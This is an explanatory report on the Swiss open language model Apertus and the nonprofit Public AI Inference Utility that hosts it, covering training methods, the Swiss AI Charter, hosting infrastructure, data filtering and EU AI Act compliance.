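# The Public AI Inference Utility and Switzerland's Apertus Language Model

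## What Apertus is and how it was trained

Apertus is a family of large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Three Swiss public institutions released it on 2 September 2025: the technical universities EPFL, in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The name is Latin for "open", and the developers published the models with the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. Few people own the hardware to run the larger model, so a separate nonprofit service, the Public AI Inference Utility, opened the same day to host Apertus for people outside Switzerland. In *Switzerland launches transparent ChatGPT alternative*, Allen (2025) described the release as an attempt to compete in a crowded field through openness and accessibility.

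Apertus is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that EPFL and ETH Zurich launched in December 2023. More than ten Swiss academic institutions support the initiative and over 800 researchers take part, according to *A language model built for the public good*, EPFL AI Center's July 2025 announcement of the model. The week of the announcement, the Swiss team previewed the model at a Geneva meeting of about 50 open-model projects and related organisations. The team promised two sizes, a release in late summer and the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, and it delivered all three. The English announcement originally claimed "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, but the editors later weakened this to "capability".

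Most of the support came as computing time. The launch announcement, EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, lists over 10 million GPU hours from CSCS (a GPU hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the federal technical universities, and contributions from partners, chiefly the telecommunications company Swisscom. The institutions did not give a value in francs for any of this support. Some of the GPU hours went to research on models for particular fields rather than to Apertus. The model's technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the main training run took about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures, downtime and a slow start.

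### Weights, tokens and two kinds of openness

Training a language model produces a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. Both models read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it requires only the weights and a suitable machine.

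Anyone can run a model privately or train it further once its developer publishes the weights, but they can't use the weights alone to find out what data the model was trained on or to repeat the training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose makers withhold some of the data or code, from fully open ones, which are released with their weights, data, recipes and code. In the slide deck *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, Schlag (2026), one of the project's leaders, classifies Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek as open-weight models. Earlier fully open models include Olmo, from the American institute AI2, and the European EuroLLM. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe the 70B version of Apertus as the first fully open model of that size to be trained on 15 trillion tokens.

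### The training run

Nearly all of the computing went into pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. Both versions of Apertus use the standard Transformer design, with 32 layers in the small model and 80 in the large one. The team's main changes were to the function that transforms signals inside each layer and to the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight adjustments. In a trial with a 3-billion-parameter model, the altered design matched the loss of a Llama-style baseline after 30 to 40% fewer tokens.

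The pretraining text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. Most of the non-English text comes from a web collection called FineWeb-2. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, the 40 largest languages in that collection make up nearly 98% of its documents, and some 1,770 languages share the rest. The model was trained on some text in these smaller languages, but that doesn't mean it can hold a conversation in them. The team also gathered around 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions, parliamentary proceedings, Swiss web pages and Romansh texts, but left that collection out of pretraining to keep the base model neutral.

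The team filtered the text for legal and privacy reasons, and used a modified loss to discourage the models from reciting it. It also changed the mixture of text over five stages. The 70B model spent its first 5 trillion tokens on broad web text with some code and basic mathematics. From 5 to 9 trillion, the team applied stricter quality filters to the English pages, and from 9 to 12 trillion it raised the share of mathematics. Between 12 and 13.5 trillion, it tightened the filters again and switched to an English collection called DCLM-Edu. The final 1.5 trillion tokens added Wikipedia, translated sentence pairs and some question-and-answer pairs, while the size of each adjustment to the weights fell to a tenth of its peak. The 8B model skipped the second stage.

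Small experiments guided the choices, and the differences between the options were slight. Mixing in DCLM-Edu raised the average benchmark accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 44.7% to 45.4%, the largest gain of any collection tested.

Apertus was trained on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, which has 10,752 NVIDIA processors. The 70B run took several months, using 2,048 processors at first and later 4,096. Engineers had to work around a graphics driver fault, patch the operating system and move data to faster storage before the training speed settled. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat without these problems would take 90 days on 4,096 processors, which matches the "4096 GPUs for 3 months" in Schlag's slides. They estimate that the processors would use about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity in that time.

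The Apertus team published its failures in detail, which developers rarely do. One was an attempt to speed up training by using lower numerical precision, which makes a computer's arithmetic faster. Apertus trained in a 16-bit format, but about 8 trillion tokens into the 8B run, the team switched much of the calculation to an 8-bit format, FP8. Throughput rose by 26.3%, from roughly 6,960 to 8,790 tokens per second on each processor, while the loss rose by only about 0.01. Training appeared stable for some 300 billion tokens. Then the loss jumped, and the team went back to the earlier state and continued in 16 bits. Because the team published this result, others planning a similar run can learn that FP8 training can look stable for hundreds of billions of tokens and still fail.

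Shrinking the adjustments to a model's weights at the end of pretraining normally improves the model markedly. It did so for the 8B model but not for the 70B model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they had set the 70B model's adjustments too small throughout training, and say that a tight schedule kept them from testing more values at full scale. If they are right, the 70B model learned less from its 15 trillion tokens than it could have.

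Up to this point, the models had worked with passages of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. Further training on about 225 billion tokens extended this context to 65,536 tokens in four doublings, so that the models could adapt gradually. About 70% of the data for this training came from the final pretraining stage, 20% was long web documents and 10% was public-domain books.

### From predicting text to answering questions

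A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. To turn Apertus into an assistant, the team next trained it on examples of requests with suitable replies, a step called instruction tuning. The examples cover 149 languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give the number of examples as about 3.8 million in one place and 4.18 million in another. Of these, 46,923 teach the six written varieties of Romansh, a Swiss national language with around 60,000 speakers, and some 6,000 more deal with Swiss German dialects.

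The last training step was preference alignment, in which the model learns which of several possible answers is better. The result depends heavily on who judges the answers. The team used Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to sort the training prompts into ordinary ones and controversial ones, where people's values would shape the answer. It ended up with 380,537 ordinary prompts and 72,698 controversial ones. The sorting matched 73% of 800 human labels, though the human labellers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items.

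For the ordinary prompts an existing scoring model rated the answers. For the controversial ones Qwen3-32B did the rating, with a written charter as its standard. In both cases the score fed into the same procedure, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization. Apertus writes ten answers to a prompt, and a candidate answer *y*, from Apertus or another model, earns a reward according to its rank among them:

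R(*y*) = (number of the ten answers that score no higher than *y*) / 10

Training then aims to multiply the probability of *y* by a factor whose logarithm is R(*y*)/b − log Z, where Z = b(e^(1/b) − 1) and b controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give an average b of about 0.03. At that value, training makes an answer more likely only if its reward is above a threshold close to 0.9, so the answer must match or beat nine of the model's own ten. Ranking also means the team does not have to trust the raw scores, which may be too high on easy prompts and too low on hard ones.

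### The Swiss AI Charter

The standard for controversial prompts is the Swiss AI Charter, a document of just over two pages that the team wrote in August 2025. Its 11 articles cover topics from response quality and harm prevention to collective decision-making and long-term sustainability. Article 10, on human agency, is typical in tone and requires that "ultimate control and decision-making authority always remain with humans". It forbids the system to develop or express interests of its own, including self-preservation and the pursuit of power, and calls for responses that keep users from becoming unhealthily dependent.

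To apply the Charter, the team gave Qwen3-32B its full text, a question and an answer, and told the model to reply with only a single number from 1 to 9. The score is an average of the nine numbers, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B assigned to each. If it put 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the answer scored 7.4. The five highest-scoring answers to each prompt then went through a round of direct comparisons.

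This is a cheap way to apply a constitution to tens of thousands of prompts, but the check on the judge was weak. The team had Qwen3-32B degrade good answers step by step, with factual errors, typos, missing parts or broken logic, and tested whether the scores fell accordingly. A judge can pass that test by recognising bad writing, so passing doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B can tell a neutral answer on a divisive referendum from a subtly partisan one, the kind of judgement the Charter exists for. Qwen3-32B also wrote some of the candidate answers it graded, so it could have favoured its own style.

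Schlag describes the resulting behaviour as trained "without direct human feedback". Human preferences still reached Apertus indirectly, because the scoring model for ordinary prompts had learned from 26 million comparisons that people and AI systems curated together. Schlag's slides also mention a diversity of AI judges, whereas the technical report on the 2025 models names only Qwen3-32B for the Charter scores. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added the updated Apertus 1.5 to its assistant Lumo. According to Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, this gave the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time.

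The public had a small say on the Charter itself. The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich, and used the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and chose how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "definitely not", with a neutral option in the middle. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3% excluding neutral answers; including them, agreement is about 91%. The 11 rates printed above the 97.3% figure average 96.4%, so the reported average looks slightly off, but the difference is unimportant. Preventing harm drew the strongest support, with 91.3% choosing "always".

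If a third of Swiss residents had objected to one of the articles, a survey of this size would very probably have shown it. But the margin of error would be four or five percentage points even for a random sample, and this sample was not random, because it consisted of volunteers from a panel and a university laboratory. The survey also had too few participants for a useful comparison of German, French, Italian and Romansh speakers, which matters because the document emphasizes Swiss diversity so heavily.

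Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the Charter captures shared Swiss values. There is reasonable evidence that the values are shared, but hardly any that they are specifically Swiss. Nobody asked people in Austria or Canada the same questions, and few people anywhere would object to accuracy, courtesy and the prevention of harm. When respondents ranked the articles by importance, verified facts and sound reasoning came first by a wide margin. The article on collective decision-making, which draws most plainly on Swiss political habits in its preference for consensus and local solutions, ranked near the bottom. People also agree more easily on principles than on particular cases, and no respondent saw a case where two articles conflicted or judged an answer from Apertus. The Initiative has said it plans to open the Charter to revision by other institutions and the public.

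## How the Inference Utility came to host Apertus and how it works

Anyone may download Apertus, but the larger model needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Each of its 70 billion parameters takes up 2 bytes, so the weights alone fill about 140 GB. Each conversation then needs working memory of its own. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it consults when it works on later tokens. It does this in each of its 80 layers and, within a layer, in 8 parallel channels called key-value heads. Each list contains 128 numbers. One token therefore occupies

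80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

and a conversation that fills the original context of 65,536 tokens needs about 21 GB. A laptop with 32 GB of memory cannot hold even the weights. The 8B version, with about 16 GB of weights, just fits.

To serve many people, a host needs only one copy of the weights, plus working memory for each conversation. Its processors have to read all 140 GB of weights to produce a single token, so computing the next token for many users in the same pass avoids a great deal of repeated reading. The cost per user falls as the machines get busier, but someone has to keep them running overnight even if they are idle.

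Public AI, the group behind the Utility, argues that the builders of public models are badly placed to run them as a service. Its *About the Inference Utility* (2025) says that national supercomputing centres have enormous computing power but lack the set-up to serve the public around the clock. A supercomputer normally works through a queue of jobs, and its operators try to keep every processor busy. But a chat service needs spare machines that can answer within seconds at any hour.

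Events have since weakened part of that argument. On 24 July 2026, CSCS (2026) announced its own inference service for Apertus 1.5. CSCS's documentation also lists open models from Google, NVIDIA and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. But the service is for the centre's own users and Swiss academics, who reach it through a programming interface, so the general public still has to go elsewhere.

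### The launch routes and the people behind the Utility

On the day Apertus was released, specialists could download its weights from Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, and Swisscom opened the model to its business customers. Swisscom also promised a separate interface to participants in a series of Swiss hackathons. The EPFL AI Center presented the Utility as the route for people outside Switzerland, but Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) also invited anyone who was "just curious". For Swiss residents who were neither Swisscom business customers nor hackathon participants, the Utility was the only announced way to try Apertus without running it themselves.

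According to Public AI's *About us*, the Utility's fiscal sponsor is Metagov, a nonprofit research lab. As fiscal sponsor, Metagov receives and manages money for the project. The lab grew out of a collaboration between Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab and became independent in 2020. Public AI's launch release, *International Access to Swiss AI's Apertus Language Model Now Available* (2025), names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as grant-makers. Public AI has not published the size of their grants.

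The Utility's lead maintainer at launch was Joshua Tan, a mathematician by training and a co-founder of Metagov. In Swisscom's launch release, Tan argued that AI can serve the public as highways, water and electricity do, and called Apertus the strongest evidence of this so far. By 2026 Tan was also interim chief technology officer at Current AI, while still leading product and strategy at Public AI, according to the Ash Center's *Joshua Tan*.

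The hosting began when the Apertus developers put the Public AI team in touch with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, as the team recalls in *Behind the scenes* (2026). The team admits that it was "relatively new to the hosting experience" and does not explain why the Swiss researchers chose it. It also had little time, because the usual open-source programs for serving language models could not run Apertus's altered design until a few weeks before the release.

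AWS engineers helped the team estimate how many machines it would need. They based the estimate on the launch of Meta's Llama 3, which had about 5,000 simultaneous users at its peak, and planned for half as many. They settled on three clusters in Zurich, each with eight NVIDIA A100 processors. AWS covered the cost with about $124,000 in credits over three months, or roughly $2.40 per processor-hour.

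An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory, depending on the version. A cluster of eight would have room for only about 8 or 23 full-length conversations, respectively, after loading the 70B weights. A target of 2,500 simultaneous users was realistic only because most chats are short and most users are reading or typing at any given moment. A host can also cap conversation length. Future AGI's *PublicAI models & pricing*, a machine-compiled list from 2026, gives the Utility's limit for the original Apertus as 8,192 tokens, an eighth of the model's maximum. The list is a weak source, but such a cap would make sense because it limits each conversation to 2.7 GB of memory.

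For September 2025, Public AI set aside over 115,000 GPU hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries, the equivalent of 160 GPUs running continuously. Amazon's three Zurich clusters would account for about 15% of that. The other donors Public AI named at launch were the cloud companies Exoscale and Cudo Compute, the government programme AI Singapore, CSCS, and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure (NCI). At the AWS price, the month's allocation would have been worth around $270,000, though the donors' hardware differed and Public AI did not report how much of the allocation users needed.

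### What happens to a question

Suppose someone asks what Switzerland and Singapore have in common, a question similar to the example in *The Life of a Chat*, Public AI's draft guide for users. The question first goes to the chat page, a modified version of the open-source program Open WebUI. The page adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. At launch, the Utility had one system prompt for Switzerland and one for Singapore, and Public AI wanted each community to decide on the wording.

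Logged-in users can also type "#" to consult a national collection of documents. The software then searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Public AI described this feature as experimental. Web search and add-ons, including a popular one for Swiss German, can change the input further. The same weights may therefore produce different answers on the Utility than on somebody's own machine, which matters when interpreting tests of Apertus that people ran through the chat page.

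The next steps take place on Amazon's systems. In *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues describe a firewall, a login service and a gateway that passes requests to the models. Developers' programs use a separate gateway. The routing software limits how much each user can request, and an Amazon product called Bedrock Guardrails screens for prohibited topics, personal data and prompt injection, which is text written to make a model ignore its instructions. By Public AI's measurements, the screening adds 5 to 8% to the response time.

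A load balancer then picks a cluster with free capacity. The cluster either belongs to the institution that built the model or is a donated one on which Public AI has installed a copy of the weights. An open-source program called vLLM runs on the cluster, groups the question with other people's and generates the replies together. This batching kept the processors in Zurich 70 to 80% busy without a queue building up. The answer then returns to the chat page, which in the early months added the line "Served from Zurich on AWS infrastructure" when it applied.

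Public AI's engineers recall that a significant share of the Utility's early traffic went outside Switzerland, to Exoscale in Austria and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. When the Apertus team wanted to show the model on stage at an AWS event in Zurich, most of the traffic had to be moved to the Swiss cluster for that week. Other accounts emphasize Swiss hosting. Jourdan and colleagues write that the Zurich installation kept user data within Swiss jurisdiction, and *Apertus 1.5*, by the Swiss web agency Liip, describes the Utility as hosted in Switzerland. Public AI said at launch that it would route requests regardless of country, so anyone whose data must stay in Switzerland would need a firmer guarantee than the load balancer provides.

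Under its privacy terms, Public AI by default does not share prompts and answers or use them for training, and users can export or delete their chats at any time. The draft guide allows staff to read chats only to run the service or to investigate security and legal problems. A donor's machine must process a prompt to answer it, so "not shared" has to mean that partners may not keep or reuse the text.

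Users who want to help improve public models can publish individual chats in an open dataset, under a licence they choose. Public AI calls this the "data flywheel". The Apertus researchers seem to have gained little from it in the first year, since they had to wait for the partnership with Proton to get direct feedback. Proton's users also volunteer their comments, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

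### From the first week to late 2026

More than 15,000 people and 300 developers used the Utility in its first week, and over 40 volunteers offered to help, according to Public AI. Two weeks after the launch, Hugging Face (2025) added the Utility to the services that can run a model directly from its pages. Public AI was then the only public, free provider among them. A member of the team wrote under the announcement that developers could send up to 20 requests a minute for free, which is plenty for trying out an idea but too few for a busy application.

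Apertus co-lead Schlag found this exposure useful. In Public AI's *Become a Model Partner*, Schlag says that many people got their first idea of the model through the Utility, and mentions a company whose system for answering tax questions in Zurich became the project's "go-to use case".

Apertus shared the service from the start with SEA-LION v4, part of a family of models that AI Singapore develops for Southeast Asian languages. The inclusion of SEA-LION shows how loosely Public AI defines a public model. Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that version 4 consists largely of adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, which have not disclosed the training data. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that AI Singapore has since built a version of SEA-LION on Apertus because it wanted to know exactly what data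 had gone into the model.

After the first three months, the team moved part of the work to ordinary Intel server processors. These are slower than graphics processors but cheaper and easier to find, and they can handle an 8-billion-parameter model. The Intel machines have hosted the small Apertus, EuroLLM and models from Spain's ALIA project. In spring 2026, Future AGI listed nine models on the Utility: two versions each of Apertus and SEA-LION, three of Olmo, and two from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center.

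Apertus 1.5 joined them on the day of its release, as Public AI announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Liip tried it there and found the 70B version available with a free account and the 8B version without a login. The new model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, four times as many as its predecessor. If its internal dimensions are unchanged, a single conversation of that length would take about 86 GB of working memory, more than half as much as the weights. Processing long documents for free is therefore much harder than hosting short chats.

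In October 2026, Public AI still invited home page visitors to try Apertus. The page still listed most of the launch partners, along with two new ones, Intel and Jülich. It no longer listed CSCS by name, but it did list the Swiss AI Initiative, to which CSCS belongs.

The number of people who use the service is harder to determine. In the most recent statement, from June 2026, Jourdan and colleagues wrote that the Utility had served "thousands of active users daily" since its launch. Their article is partly an advertisement, since Tan is one of its four authors and the others work for AWS or Intel. It gives no exact count or trend. Public AI's home page gives no figures for users, running costs or outages. The first-week numbers are still the most precise available, and they date from a week of worldwide press coverage.

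### How much of a utility it is

The Inference Utility lacks the steady customer income of a water or electricity company and the legal duty to supply that such companies usually have. It depends on donated machines, and donations can end, as the three-month limit on Amazon's credits shows. It also chooses what to supply partly by publicity value. Public AI tells model builders that it gives priority to projects with a national or scientific identity, government support and "a news hook or tie-in".

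Amazon's role is also awkward because Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* says the pilot will prove that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech". The login service, database, file storage and safety filter in the published design are all Amazon products. The team could fairly easily replace the Zurich processors with another donor's, but moving everything else would mean rebuilding much of the service. Using Amazon was still reasonable for a few people with a deadline, and AWS gave them engineers' time as well as machines.

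Public AI's funding plans are closer to a media company's. On launch day it wrote that donated processors and "advertising subsidies" supported free access, and that it was testing paid "Plus" and "Pro" tiers. It hoped to let people earn the extra features by contributing data, much as volunteers write Wikipedia, with subscriptions as a possible supplement. Five months later Sanders and Schneier still described advertising and subscriptions as future options, and Public AI has reported no income from either.

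The Utility answers such doubts by arguing that a service can be public without belonging to a state. Its chat software is open for anyone to inspect, and it promises to be fully open about its funding, its choice of models and its operating principles. It has been more open about its software than about its funding, since it names its donors but not what most of them give. Outsiders also cannot inspect how Amazon's filter works. Public AI intends to secure the service in the long run with contributions from states and institutions. Public computing centres in Switzerland, Germany and Australia already contribute in kind, but Public AI has not announced any cash funding from a government.

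Public control is a harder problem than funding. Sanders and Schneier, longtime campaigners for public AI, object that even Apertus lacks the political oversight citizens expect of a water or power company, because the scientists want to keep control of their project. The objection applies more strongly to the Utility, since a private American nonprofit sponsors it and voters cannot replace its managers. Sanders and Schneier also report that a cooperative called the Swiss Public Inference Utility has formed to work with the Swiss AI Initiative. A cooperative would at least give its members a vote, but Sanders and Schneier do not say who the members are or whether it has any tie to Public AI's service.

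Unlike a water company's customers, users of the Utility can get the same product elsewhere. The Swiss cloud company Infomaniak offers Apertus 1.5 to developers, Proton offers it in Lumo, and in September 2026 the Swiss AI Initiative was promoting an "inference ecosystem" around the model. If the donations ended, people could still use Apertus, though they might have to pay for it.

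## Openness and the claim of EU AI Act compliance

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Apertus team released the model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training code, scripts that rebuild the training data, the evaluation suites and several smaller datasets. Researchers can test successive checkpoints to find out when the model acquired an ability. The team licensed the models under Apache 2.0 and its code under similarly permissive terms.

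Apertus 1.5 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, but users have to leave contact details and accept an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights from Hugging Face. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, the technical report (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), explains that this also allows the team to send updates to people who run the model. The licence itself does not restrict what people do with the model and lets them pass copies on, so someone who gets the weights second-hand may never see the policy.

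The openness of the data has practical limits. The team's scripts repeat the filtering of public web collections that produced the pretraining text, but the raw material runs to hundreds of terabytes, so few outsiders could rebuild all of it. Some of the image collections used for Apertus 1.5 are lists of web addresses from which the team downloaded the pictures, and some of those pictures will probably be gone in a few years.

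The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* (2025) assesses the model on 14 criteria. It rates the data, weights, code, documentation and licence favourably but notes four gaps: no preprint, no peer-reviewed paper, no package for Ollama (a program for running models at home) and no free or commercial programming interface. The entry dates from the first days after the release, and most of the gaps soon closed. The technical report appeared, and Hugging Face added the Inference Utility as a free provider. The language-technology conference ACL accepted the report in April 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, the project's home page at the time.

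### Opt-outs

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may not collect. Most web collections follow, at most, the version in place on the day of the crawl. The Apertus team also applied later objections to text collected earlier. It fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million domains that contribute the most English text and the million that contribute the most text in other languages. If a site's file blocked all crawlers or any of 11 AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team deleted the site's text from every crawl back to 2013. This cut the English collection FineWeb-Edu from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion (about 8%) and the multilingual FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion to 45 trillion (about 4%).

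The filter removes only sites known to object, so it kept sites without a robots.txt file and sites too small to make the ranking. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues calculated that keeping only sites in their robots.txt database would have removed roughly 96% of MINT-1T, a collection of web pages with images. Excluding only the known objectors removed about 2%. Well over 90% of the collection therefore comes from sites whose robots.txt the team had never checked. The team could not apply the filter to some other image collections, which record only where a picture is hosted and not the page it appeared on.

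The list of objections is also older than the newest training data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the official disclosure for Apertus 1.5, gives April 2026 as the cutoff for the pretraining data but January 2025 as the date of the opt-outs. Content from a site that first objected in mid-2025 could therefore still be in the training data for Apertus 1.5, unless the original crawler respected the objection. The institute also promises in the summary to respect opt-outs "by all websites", but checking only the largest domains cannot ensure this.

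Text may still be under copyright even if nobody has opted it out. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people mine lawfully accessible text unless the rightsholder has objected, so the Apertus rule follows the logic of EU law fairly closely. But only a site's owner controls its robots.txt, so a novelist whose book was copied onto someone else's site cannot use the file to object. The permissive licences the team emphasizes don't solve this problem either, because the licence on a web collection such as FineWeb-2 covers the collection and not the pages in it.

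### Personal data and toxic text

The EPFL AI Center said in its launch announcement that the filtering removes personal data, but the software looks for only three patterns: email addresses, IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) and IBAN bank account numbers. It replaces each with a neutral marker. It does not look for names, phone numbers or home addresses, so a page about somebody's illness would lose the email address and keep everything else. The team left code and mathematics out of this step because harmless strings there match the patterns too often.

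To filter out toxic text, the team trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The training examples were labeled for bias based on origin, gender, religion and disability, and for violence and abuse. The team then removed the 5% of documents with the worst scores in each language, regardless of how much toxic text that language's web pages contained. The other 1,800 or so languages had no such filter.

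It also missed much of the English text. The team exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, reasoning that selecting for educational content had already cleaned them. These were the only English web collections in the first stage of training and in the last two, so the English classifier affected only part of the text used in the stages between. For the images and audio in Apertus 1.5, the team mostly relied on whatever filtering the dataset publishers had done.

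### Goldfish loss

A model that recites its training text can infringe copyright or expose private information. The team tried to prevent this with Goldfish loss, a method that other researchers proposed in 2024. Normally a model learns from its prediction of every token. Goldfish loss leaves out about one token in 50:

Loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, given all the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The omitted tokens stay in the model's input, but training does not correct its predictions of them. At a rate of 2%, the loss left out about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens.

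The gaps have to fall in the same places each time a passage recurs, or the model would learn the missing tokens from a later copy. The software therefore decides whether a token counts in training by using a hash, a number computed from the 50 tokens up to that point. When the trained model starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at each gap, and a wrong guess tends to lead it away from the original.

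The public summary states that the technique "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. This claim is too strong, because the gaps are 50 tokens apart only on average. If each token has a 2% chance of being omitted, a stretch of 50 tokens has about a 36% chance of having no gap (0.98⁵⁰), and a stretch of 100 tokens about a 13% chance. A model can also fill many gaps correctly from grammar alone.

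The experimental results are more convincing. The team planted excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data, repeating each between 1 and 128 times. It then gave the models the beginning of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The main measure was Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that the output reproduces in the same order, with gaps allowed. Unrelated text scores about 0.18 because common words line up by chance. The 70B model scored 0.175 on excerpts it had never seen and 0.180 on those it had seen 128 times. The longest exact match rose from about 5 tokens to 6.

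Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ruled out repetitive output as the cause of the low scores. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it often fell into loops, and looping text scores low whether or not the model has memorized the original. The scores above come from a second test, in which the model chose tokens with some randomness and its output was nearly as varied as the real books.

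The team did not train a second 70B model with the ordinary loss for comparison, which would have meant paying for the whole run twice. They instead trained matched pairs of smaller models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 83 billion tokens. Goldfish loss suppressed recitation at all three sizes, though at 8 billion parameters the recitation scores still rose slightly for the most repeated texts.

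Among 10,672 planted excerpts, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, meaning the model reproduced most of the passage. All 22 came from famous works, including Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the US Constitution and the Bible. Many copies of these works are on the web, with different line breaks and spacing. A single changed token changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens left out of another. The same could happen with popular song lyrics, which also circulate in many slightly different versions and are often still under copyright. The low average score is therefore weak evidence about how much of such texts the model would reproduce.

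### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on anyone who places a general-purpose AI model (one that can be used for many tasks) on the EU market, including providers based in Switzerland. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before the Apertus release. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026.

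Article 53 contains four main duties, and open-source models are exempt from two of them. The guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that these two duties would be redundant or impractical for models that anyone can inspect.

| Duty under Article 53 | Does it apply to an open-source model without systemic risk? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No |
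| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes |

To qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Apertus seems to meet this, although a regulator could ask whether the acceptable-use policy restricts use. Losing the exemption would do little harm, since the team has already published much of what the two waived duties require. The Act also excuses open-source providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there, which may be why the representative field in the Swiss summary still contains the template's instructions.

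The exemptions end if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weights should change. For the 70B model this gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' more detailed count came to 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two thirds of the threshold. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Apertus 1.5 added some 2 trillion tokens, bringing the total to around 7.6 × 10²⁴, assuming the same compute per token. About 5 trillion more tokens would take the 70B model past the threshold. The provider would then have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks,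 report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has not announced such a decision about Apertus.

For Apertus in its current form, complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models mainly means having a copyright policy and a public summary. The team has published both. The policy appears on the model card and in a document that the team calls its code of practice. This document is separate from the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to the public summary, the provider has not signed the EU code, but the Act does not require it to.

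### The public summary and its grades

The summary is supposed to help rightsholders find out whether a developer used their work. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* calls for a list of the main data collections and a narrative account of the other sources.

Apertus had its summary ready at launch, when almost no other model did. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing new models without a meaningful summary. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only five summaries from any provider. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which grades the summaries. The lab's *Apertus* (2026) gave the original summary 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness to rightsholders, the highest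 marks of the early group. Its main criticism was that the summary described the content too vaguely, as text from "web documents", without naming categories such as educational pages or code.

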